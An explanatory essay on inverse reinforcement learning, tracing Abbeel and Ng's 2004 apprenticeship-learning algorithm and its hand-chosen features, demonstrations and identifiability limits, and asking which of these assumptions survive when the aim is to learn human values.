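# The assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning in robotics, and which of them hold when the goal is to learn human values

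## How inverse reinforcement learning works and how it was proposed for learning human values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Roboticists took it up in the early 2000s because people find many skills, such as driving, easier to demonstrate than to describe in numbers. From the mid-2010s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it for the much larger task of learning what people value so that machines can act on it.

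This larger task is called value learning. A system that had learned human values would have to act on them in situations that nobody had demonstrated. The robotics algorithms worked under restrictions that their designers could impose, because the designers chose the task, the demonstrator and the final test. Anyone who wants to infer human values from behaviour can control far less, so it matters what purpose each restriction served.

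### A driving problem and its inverse

IRL papers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it six parts. For a car on a highway they might look like this:

- **States.** Every situation that the model tells apart. A simple driving model could record which lane the car is in and how far away the nearest car in that lane is.
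- **Actions.** What the agent can do in a state, such as steer into the left, middle or right lane.
- **Transition probabilities.** For each state and action, how likely each next state is. If the driver steers into the middle lane just behind a slower car, a collision a moment later is likely. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.
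- **A starting distribution.** How likely the agent is to begin in each state.
- **A discount factor, written γ.** A number between 0 and 1 that says how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.
- **A reward function, written R.** Perhaps 1 for each moment in the right lane and −10 for each moment in contact with another car.

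A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Its value is the discounted total reward it collects on average, which is the reward now, plus γ times the reward at the next step, plus γ² times the reward at the step after that, and so on. Under the rewards above, with γ at 0.9, a car that stayed in the right lane forever without touching anyone would collect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Once all six parts are specified, reinforcement learning algorithms can compute the best policy.

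An IRL problem is an MDP with the reward missing. The learner, which is the algorithm that infers the reward, is given a record of a demonstrator's behaviour instead. (Robotics papers usually call the demonstrator an "expert".) The record may be the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, which are the sequences of states the demonstrator passed through. The task is to find a reward function that explains this behaviour. Control engineers knew a version of the problem long before it was called IRL, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control.

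Inverse reinforcement learning has a machine learn the driver's reward function instead of copying the driver's actions, because the reward function is supposed to carry over to new situations. Abbeel and Ng argue that traffic is different on every trip, so a car cannot safely repeat a recorded path. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the argument more generally. Even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while a learned reward still applies and the machine only has to plan again.

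The problem has no single answer. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy collects zero, so whatever the driver did was optimal. No recording of the driver's behaviour, however long, can rule out this explanation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a researcher who may place the agent in one new environment after another, and even these experiments cannot rule out the zero reward. An agent with no preferences can also behave just like one that has them, so any algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with no preferences must misread some agent that has them.

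A reward of zero everywhere is only one of many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state raises every policy's total by the same amount, and doubling all the rewards doubles all the totals. Neither change affects which policy is best, so neither can be detected from behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, sets out the result for a finite set of states. Write a₁ for the action that the policy takes. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

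(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R is the list of rewards, one per state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps to its policy. So the condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to better states than the observed action does. If every state has the same reward, such as zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds.

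Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best action by as much as possible, and small rewards that are zero in most states. Both preferences can be written into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. These rules are sensible ways to select a reward, but they are not evidence that the agent has that reward.

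Researchers are still working on this ambiguity a quarter of a century later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing it in 1998, and show that for one class of problems an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still call the problem inherently ill-posed. They study what to do when rewards that fit the recorded behaviour equally well lead to different policies in a new setting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the whole set of rewards that fit, and shrinks it by adding demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators.

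### The 2004 algorithm, step by step

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by seeking only a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, which is possible without knowing that reward. They called this task apprenticeship learning.

Their way in was an assumption about the form of the reward. A designer first lists k reward features, which are measurable properties of a state, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a car these might be "in the right lane" or "touching another car". The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

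R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The reward is a weighted sum of k known features φ, with unknown weights w. The value of a policy π is therefore w·μ(π), where μ(π) denotes the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average. Two policies with the same k feature expectations are equally good under every choice of weights.

The algorithm uses this in a loop.

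1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories.
2. Pick some policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, with the length of w held to at most 1, under which the demonstrator most outperforms all the policies found so far. In symbols, choose w to maximise the smallest of the differences w·(μ_E − μ_j), where j runs over those policies. Call the result the margin, t.
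4. If t is no larger than a small tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise treat w·φ(s) as if it were the true reward, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.
6. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

Step 3 is the inverse part. It guesses what the demonstrator could be trying to achieve, given that none of the policies found so far has achieved it. Geometrically, μ_E is a point in k-dimensional space, the policies found so far are other points, and the step finds the direction that best separates μ_E from the rest. Abbeel and Ng note that this is the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard tool for sorting data into two classes. They also give a simpler version that replaces the optimisation with a geometric projection and converged slightly faster in their tests.

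In an invented example, the two features are the share of time spent in the right lane and the share of time spent in contact with another car. The demonstrator never touches another car and scores 0.7 and 0. Slower cars get in the way, so 70 per cent is the most time any driver can spend in the right lane without contact. The random first policy scores 0.2 and 0.1. The demonstrator differs from it mostly in time spent in the right lane, so step 3 gives weights of about 0.98 for the right lane and −0.20 for contact, with a margin of 0.51. The best policy for those weights stays in the right lane all the time and drives through any cars in its way, scoring 1.0 and 0.2.

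On the second pass, the algorithm must choose weights that also score the demonstrator above this policy. The new weights are about 0.12 for the right lane and −0.99 for contact, and the margin falls to 0.16. The best policy under these weights is to avoid every car and stay in the right lane when it is free. The demonstrator does the same, so the margin drops to zero and the loop stops.

The example also shows that the final weights reveal little about how much the driver minds crashing. They make contact about eight times as bad as the right lane is good, but in this small world any ratio above one and a half produces the same driving. The demonstrator may regard a crash as twice as bad as the right lane is good, or a million times as bad, and the recording would be identical. Any ratio in this range is enough to copy the driving, but the recording gives no reason to think that the algorithm's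 ratio is the driver's own.

Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward, and that their guarantees depend only on nearly matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. They prove that the algorithm always ends, that the number of rounds grows only a little faster than the number of features, and that a limited number of recorded demonstrations is enough to achieve this near match.

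The loop returns a collection of policies, and Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose among them. The designer can examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. Alternatively, a computer can find the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations come closest to the demonstrator's, then draw one policy at random, in the mixture's proportions, at the start of each drive. For example, a car might use the nasty policy on about one drive in ten and the careful policy on the rest. The second method needs no human judgement, but the mixture can match the demonstrator on average without matching on any particular drive.

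### Two minutes of driving

Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator for their main demonstration. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it keeps catching up with other cars. Three of its five actions steer it into one of the lanes, and the other two steer it off the road to drive along the left or right side. Because the car cannot brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash.

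They used 15 features. Five record the car's position: left lane, middle lane, right lane, off-road left and off-road right. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in steps of one car length, from seven lengths in one direction to two in the other. A distance of zero means a collision.

One of the two authors then drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. Sampling ten times a second gave one trajectory of 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left and any lane to the verge. The "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane and left the road to avoid cars in that lane, while "right lane nasty" kept to the verge and came back onto the road to hit them. The fifth style stayed in the middle lane and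 ignored other cars. For each style the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and a person picked the final policy by inspection.

Abbeel and Ng report feature expectations for the driver and for the policy they picked. The figures for the five positions add up to one, so we can read them as shares of driving time.

| Style | Time in collision: driver / learned policy | Time in right lane: driver / learned policy | Learned weight on collision |
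|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% / 0.0% | 59.8% / 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0% / 0.0% | 70.6% / 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29.1% / 26.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | +0.009 |

This is a good result for two minutes of data. The collision weight has the right sign for all four drivers who either avoided or sought collisions, and it is close to zero for the one who ignored other cars. The policy learned from the nasty driver spends more time in collision than the driver did.

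The weights are less convincing in detail. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the learned weights for the two lanes are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The right-lane-nasty driver spent 71 per cent of the time off the road on the right, yet the weight for that position was slightly lower than the weight for the right lane. Abbeel and Ng say only that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and repeat that the theory guarantees nothing about them. This hardly matters for their purpose, since the driving looked right.

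The driver was a person acting out a style, so the simulator had no true reward against which Abbeel and Ng could score the learned policies. They relied on comparing feature totals and watching the videos, and judged that the algorithm had qualitatively reproduced each style. Somebody also chose one policy by eye from about thirty candidates. The method itself does not distinguish good driving from bad. It fitted a reward that favors collisions as readily as one that penalizes them, and the people running the experiment decided which driver was worth copying.

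### From driving styles to human values

According to a footnote early in the 2004 paper, a reward function may be easy to state in English. When we drive, for example, the "true" reward we are trying to maximise is perhaps our "personal happiness". The practical problem is to write happiness as an explicit function of the states, so that a reinforcement learning algorithm can work with it. The paper then discusses driving in terms of lanes and distances.

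Leaving what the driver wants out of life to a footnote was the right engineering decision, because a machine can reproduce someone's driving from lanes and distances whether or not those features capture it. For value learning, though, what the person wants out of life is what the machine has to learn. The weights on lanes describe a person's happiness only on one kind of road, in one kind of traffic, and a machine can't use them to work out what the same person wants in a kitchen or a hospital.

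The idea of using IRL to study human and animal behaviour is older than its use in robotics. IRL goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell suggested that the method could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard for a scientist to specify. Russell's bibliography includes work on bees foraging and on horses changing gait. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) lists two uses for the method, learning skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and finding the reward function that a natural system is optimising.

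Only the second aim requires the true reward. Abbeel and Ng pursued the first in 2004, as did much of the robotics research that followed. Later researchers found better ways to handle ambiguity and imperfect demonstrators, and by 2008 they were fitting rewards to GPS records of drivers on a real road network. This work usually produced a policy, with the reward as an intermediate step.

Russell returned to the larger question in 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). That November, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge, Russell (2014) argued that if a machine's objective includes only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. For example, if a car's reward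 covers speed and lane position but not pedestrians, a capable planner has no reason to slow down for one.

In a second essay on Edge, from about 2015, Russell offered IRL as one possible solution to the problem stated in that comment. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. Russell added that the robot learns to play its part in a joint decision problem so that human values are satisfied as far as possible, and does not learn to want coffee itself.

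He did not expect this to be easy. Humans, he wrote, are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and their values vary from region to region. But he argued that there is a great deal of evidence to learn from, because most of what people have written or filmed concerns human actions and, more importantly, what other people thought of them. He also argued that a machine which starts with very broad assumptions about what humans might value, and which is averse to risk, would study and ask questions at length before it did anything serious. This differs considerably from the 2004 algorithm, in which the learner asks nothing and the data come from one driver.

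Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formalized the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They begin by observing that IRL looks like a simple solution to value alignment, the problem of giving a machine the same objectives as the people it serves. The robot watches a human, infers the human's reward and acts on it. They find two faults in this approach. First, a robot that simply adopts the reward of a human who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, standard IRL assumes that the human does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, so it can't account for a person who teaches the robot to make coffee by slowing down, explaining the steps and pointing out where the spare beans are.

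Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that the human observes and the robot does not. The robot therefore benefits from learning about θ and the human from teaching it, even though neither is programmed to do so. They prove that this game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information, in which the robot needs to keep only its current belief about θ from the past.

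One of their examples shows why an expert demonstration can be the wrong one to give. A human can make two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples. Afterwards a robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Take a human who very slightly prefers paperclips, with θ at 0.52. Working alone, this person makes two paperclips, which is optimal by a hair. If the robot began with all values of θ equally likely, it now concludes that θ lies somewhere above one half, 0.75 on average, and turns out 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. Had the human made one of each, the same robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on the demonstration and gains 3.2 on what follows. (The values of θ and the sums are an illustration; the set-up is from the paper.)

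Russell (2017) presented this idea as a programme in slides for a January 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best source of information about them. An undated set of Russell's slides on the same subject adds to the list of human failings, including "nasty" and "computationally limited".

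The cooperative game corrected two faults in plain IRL but kept much of the rest of its setup. There is still one human, who knows θ, and θ stays fixed throughout the game.

### What the original method took for granted

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) say that a user of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm has to assume that the world is known well enough to solve the MDP once a reward is supplied, that the reward is linear in the features, that the trajectories come from an optimal policy, and that the starting state is known. The slides are stricter than the paper about optimality. Abbeel and Ng say it may help to think of the demonstrator as optimal, but they don't require it, because their algorithm matches whatever the demonstrator did. They do need the demonstrator's behavior to be worth matching. The slides omit other assumptions because these are part of the set-up and the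 test, where a robotics engineer has little reason to notice them.

| Assumption | Its form in the 2004 paper | The work it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features chosen by hand | 15 features for position and distance | Cut the search from a number for every state to 15 weights |
| A demonstrator who is good at the task | An author driving each style on purpose | Made the demonstrator's feature totals a sensible target |
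| A known world and a clean record | A simulator, with every state visible | Let the learner compute the best policy for each guess at the weights, and count features directly |
| One demonstrator with one reward | One driver and one style per run | Gave the learner a single target to match |
| A task with a fixed end | Two-minute drives, with discounted totals cut off after a finite number of steps | Let a short recording stand for the whole task |
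| A reward that does not change | One set of weights for the whole drive | Let every moment of the recording count as evidence about the same weights |
| A test of performance alone | Comparison of feature totals, and a look at the driving | Made it unnecessary to find the true reward |

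## Reward features chosen by hand

When an engineer lists the reward features in advance, the learner has to find one weight per feature instead of one number per state. Abbeel and Ng tested the effect of this in a second experiment, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where an arbitrary reward function would need 16,384 numbers. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave the learner one feature per region, so it had only 64 weights to find, most of them zero. After a few demonstrations from an agent that followed the best policy, the learner performed almost as well as that agent. Methods that copied the agent's actions directly needed far more demonstrations or never caught up. The learner needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng also told it which regions carried any reward.

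### How many demonstrations are enough

Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are always enough. Let m be the number of recorded trajectories. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable gap between the demonstrator's total reward and the learned policy's, and δ, the acceptable risk of missing that target. The guarantee holds if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The number of states does not appear, because the learner uses the demonstrations only to estimate k averages, one for each feature. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one of these averages is badly off, and the limit shrinks exponentially as m grows. With k averages there are k chances of a bad estimate, which is where the k inside the logarithm comes from. The k in front arises because the errors in the separate averages combine, so each average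 has to be more precise when there are more of them.

The driving simulator had 15 features. No policy can collect more than 1/(1−γ) in total reward, so setting ε(1−γ) to 0.1 allows a shortfall of a tenth of that maximum. With δ at 0.05, the bound's first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and its second is log(600), about 6.4, so the bound is about 19,200 trajectories. For 10,000 features and the same tolerances, the factors are 2 million and 12.9, and the bound is about 26 million trajectories.

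Abbeel and Ng used one trajectory per driving style. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for any world and any demonstrator. A particular case may need far fewer, but the theorem's guarantee then doesn't apply, so it doesn't cover the driving results. For larger problems, the growth in this number matters more than the exact figures. With 667 times as many features, the guarantee requires about 1,340 times as many demonstrations.

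### A feature that nobody listed

Whoever chooses the features has to know which ones to list. Suppose a driver slows down near schools because children may run into the road, but the learner's only feature is speed. If the driver is recorded on the streets around a school, they drive slower than the learner's random first policy, so the learner gives speed a negative weight. Under that reward, the best plan is to drive as slowly as possible, even on a motorway.

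Adding motorway driving to the recording does not solve the problem. Suppose the driver spends half the time near schools at 20 km/h and half on the motorway at 110, which averages 65. A car that drives at 65 everywhere, including past the schools, has the same average. Without discounting, its feature expectations match the driver's exactly, so it meets the algorithm's criterion for success. But matching features guarantees equal performance only if the driver's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, which is not true of this driver.

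Abbeel and Ng anticipated the objection and gave two answers. First, the assumption is mild when the list of features is rich enough. With a separate feature for every combination of state and action, a weighted sum can express any reward function. Second, an incomplete list does limited harm. If the true reward is w·φ(s) + u(s), where u(s) is the part the features don't explain, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by an amount at most proportional to the largest absolute value of u(s).

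The protection from the second answer depends on how much reward the features miss. The unexplained part changes any policy's total by at most u_max/(1−γ), so it can open a gap of up to twice that between two policies. With γ at 0.99, a policy can collect at most 100. If the features miss no more than 0.01 of reward in any state, the gap is at most 2. If they miss 0.5 in some states, it can reach the full 100.

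Both answers are reasonable for a highway simulator, where an engineer who sees the car misbehave can add a feature and run the algorithm again. They are much weaker for value learning. A rich list of features increases the number of demonstrations needed. In the extreme case of one feature per state, a recording carries no information about the reward in states the demonstrator never visited, which are exactly where value learning is supposed to produce good behaviour. The second answer depends on the state where the list fits the reward worst. The things missing from a list of human values may be the ones that matter most, as the children matter far more than speed to the school driver.

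### Measuring what the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on this kind of damage. The true reward is w*·φ(s), with the length of w* fixed at 1. The learner does not observe φ(s) but Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that drops some features or blends them together. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

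ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the features that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is the most that an undetectable change of length 1 can alter the true reward. It is 0 when nothing the learner misses affects the true reward. If the true weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on the safety of children, and the learner sees only speed, the teaching risk is 0.8. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly on the features it sees, their true performance differs by at most the teaching risk times the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies.

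Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right end and move back and forth between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. A policy that does the same at the left end earns −0.75 per step but visits the middle cell equally often. The two policies look identical to the learner, so it may adopt either. The teaching risk here is 1, the maximum, because the one feature the learner sees carries no reward.

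A teacher who knows about this blind spot can limit the harm by demonstrating behavior that earns less reward. If the teacher moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, earning 0.25 per step, the worst behavior the learner can find that matches the demonstration earns −0.25.

The better remedy is to give the learner more features. In the algorithm Haug and colleagues propose, the teacher adds one feature each round, the one from a fixed set that lowers the teaching risk most. They tested it in 100 random grid worlds, each with 100 true features and 70 that the teacher could add. It beat adding features at random and did about as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's response to every candidate. They also found that their bound was pessimistic, since learners often did well despite a fairly high teaching risk.

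However, the teacher must know w*, the true reward weights, to compute the teaching risk. Haug and colleagues point out that a teacher who could pass on any feature could simply pass on w*·φ(s), the reward itself, so they assume the teacher cannot do this. A domain expert training a robot may fit this description, knowing the weights but able to install only certain sensors. The teaching risk explains why a missing feature is dangerous, but a value learner cannot use it to check its own list of features, because nobody knows the true weights for human values.

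### Features that the algorithm builds

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm that builds reward features itself instead of relying on a person to supply the right ones. It starts with a large collection of simple component features and, as Levine and colleagues describe it, combines those relevant to the demonstrations into logical conjunctions. Conjunctions can express preferences that a weighted sum of the separate features cannot. For example, a driver may have no fixed attitude to high speed or to police cars, but a strong one to high speed near a police car.

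They tested the method in a highway simulator with a "lawful" and an "outlaw" driver, and showed the learned driving on a stretch of road not used in training. For the lawful driver, their algorithm had a misprediction rate of 22.9 per cent. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm had a rate of 38.6 per cent, not much better than the 42.7 per cent of a random baseline. The driver's average speed was 2.41 on the simulator's scale, compared with 2.31 for the new method and 1.05 for Abbeel and Ng's. These figures suggest how much the older method depended on a short list of features already tailored to the task.

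Levine and colleagues also ran a rival method, MMPBoost, which constructs new features but cannot discard useless ones. Irrelevant features overwhelmed it. When they started it with a speed feature they knew to be relevant, it matched the lawful driver's average speed of 2.41 exactly, but it still sometimes sped in the right lane, which the driver did not do. The version trained on the outlaw driver often sped near police cars, the same kind of failure as the car that does 65 km/h past a school.

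Later methods dropped the weighted sum. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learned a nonlinear reward while estimating how relevant each feature was to the demonstrator. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, represented the cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed, as a neural network. They report that their method needed no painstaking feature design and outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks and on real robots handling objects.

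A neural network can in principle find a feature that no engineer thought of, but it can also find one that merely correlates with the right one in the data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learner used pairs of trajectories, each labelled with the better one, rather than demonstrations alone. A computer produced the labels from a known true reward, so they could check the outcome. They trained each reward network on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on new ones and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

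| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and spinning the arm can make its joints move very fast. The feeding robot had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so being further forward had coincided with being closer to the mouth. The network rewarded being further forward, so the robot carried the spoon towards the back of the person's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the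 right and agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

Three further experiments by Tien and colleagues help show how much an engineer's choice of features still matters. As they removed more irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, whose mistake concerned the spoon's position, which the true reward did depend on.

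In a second experiment they hid a relevant feature. The feeding robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward network could observe everything the true reward depended on, and 4.0 per cent when the network could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so the restricted view was enough to do the task but not to learn the correct reward.

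In the third experiment, more data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a hand-designed feature that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The original inputs already contained the raw information for this feature, but the network had not learned to combine it.

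These results come from small networks on three tasks, and larger models may learn such features more easily. A learner can also take its features from a model already trained on many related tasks, so it only has to infer a short list of weights from the demonstrations. This helps when the training tasks, which someone still has to choose, involve the same concerns as the new one.

### Features that people teach

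A person who watches a robot make a mistake often knows what it overlooked. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, uses that knowledge. In their example, a robot arm carries a mug over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If the robot has no feature for distance to the laptop, no choice of weights explains the push well.

The robot detects this with a number that measures how well its existing features account for the correction. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a later paper on the same approach, the robot updates its weights as usual when this number is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person does this by guiding the arm through movements that *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) calls feature traces. For the laptop, the person starts with the mug directly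 above it, where the problem is worst, and guides the arm to a place where there is no problem. The robot assumes that the new feature's value falls from near 1 to near 0 without rising along the way. Several traces from different heights and in different directions let it learn the feature's value across the space. In the 2022 paper, the experimenters collected 20 traces for most features and 40 for the harder ones, such as whether the arm is between two objects.

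This is much better than having to list everything in advance, since the person has to recognise only one omission at a time. It also has theoretical support from Haug and colleagues, who prove that, under a technical condition, when the teaching risk is above zero, the policy that is best under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. A perfect demonstrator therefore looks imperfect to a learner with missing features, so a poor fit is a reason to ask for help. But a clumsy push also produces a poor fit, and the learner cannot tell from the fit alone whether a feature is missing or the person made a mistake.

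Feature traces suit properties that a person can produce on demand and then reduce, such as how close a mug is to a laptop. They would be unsafe for teaching a car to avoid children, because the trace would have to start with the car among them, and it is hard to see what a trace for honesty or privacy would look like. The person also has to notice the robot's mistake before teaching can start, which is easy in a tabletop task but much harder when the harm is slow or affects someone else.

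### Features that are themselves values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) replaces features such as lanes and distances at the top level of the reward with named values. For each value, experts first compare pairs of trajectories and state how much better one serves that value than the other. A neural network learns a separate reward for each value from these comparisons. IRL then infers from a particular agent's behavior how much weight that agent gives to each value. A person can read the resulting weights and see, for instance, that a driver gives comfort twice the weight of fuel economy.

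Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, which has 1,200 states, a firefighter in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, even at great personal risk). They created six agents with different known weights, and the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002.

The second simulation used part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the agents' route choices perfectly but often got the weights wrong. For one agent, whose actual weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads in this network also uses less fuel, so a driver who wants only to save time behaves much like one who also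 cares about the environment. On a network where driving on fast roads used more fuel, the actual and inferred weights could lead to different routes.

Both tests were easier than learning from real people. The agents were programs that already followed a weighted sum of the listed values, the comparisons came from the true rewards, and the second step used the agents' exact policies instead of recorded trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that someone has already identified the relevant values and that everyone agrees on what each means. They acknowledge that people may disagree, since one person may take fairness to mean balanced give and take and another an equal division of work. People therefore still choose the features by hand, but at the level of values, where omissions are probably easier to spot and disagreements about meaning are harder to settle.

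### Whether values trade off at fixed rates

Even with a complete list of named values, a weighted sum still assumes that each value trades against every other at a fixed rate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the highway although it is slower. One point of sustainability is always worth half a point of efficiency to this driver, whether the trip is to the beach or to a hospital. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the assumption strict and accept that it limits the value systems they can represent.

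A richer reward function removes part of the problem. A feature for minutes lost in an emergency lets the rate differ between the two trips, and a neural network can make the rate depend on anything it observes. But these repairs still assume that some rate exists once we have fully described the circumstances. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that no such rate exists for some human values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Berlin's argument to machines. If liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, there are no correct weights to find, and an algorithm that returns weights has imposed them.

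The small-improvement argument shows why assigning a number to each outcome cannot represent some people's values. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying home to care for her father, and after long thought she finds neither better. If the two were equal in value, a slightly higher salary would make the job better, but she finds that it doesn't. So the options are not equal, even though neither is better. No reward function can fit her values, because it would assign each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

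One could object that she has a ranking but does not know it, or that her ranking is too vague to reflect a small raise. Philosophers still dispute the point. Spizzirri relies heavily on Berlin's view, so the case against a single reward function is only as strong as that view.

The best technical reply, which does not depend on who wins that dispute, is to have the machine keep a separate reward for each value and rule out an option only if another is better on at least one value and worse on none. The remaining options form a Pareto frontier, and the machine need not rank them. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the machine still has to pick one option when it acts. Spizzirri objects to all three ways it could pick: applying hidden weights brings back the common measure, picking arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human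 values, and asking a person does not scale.

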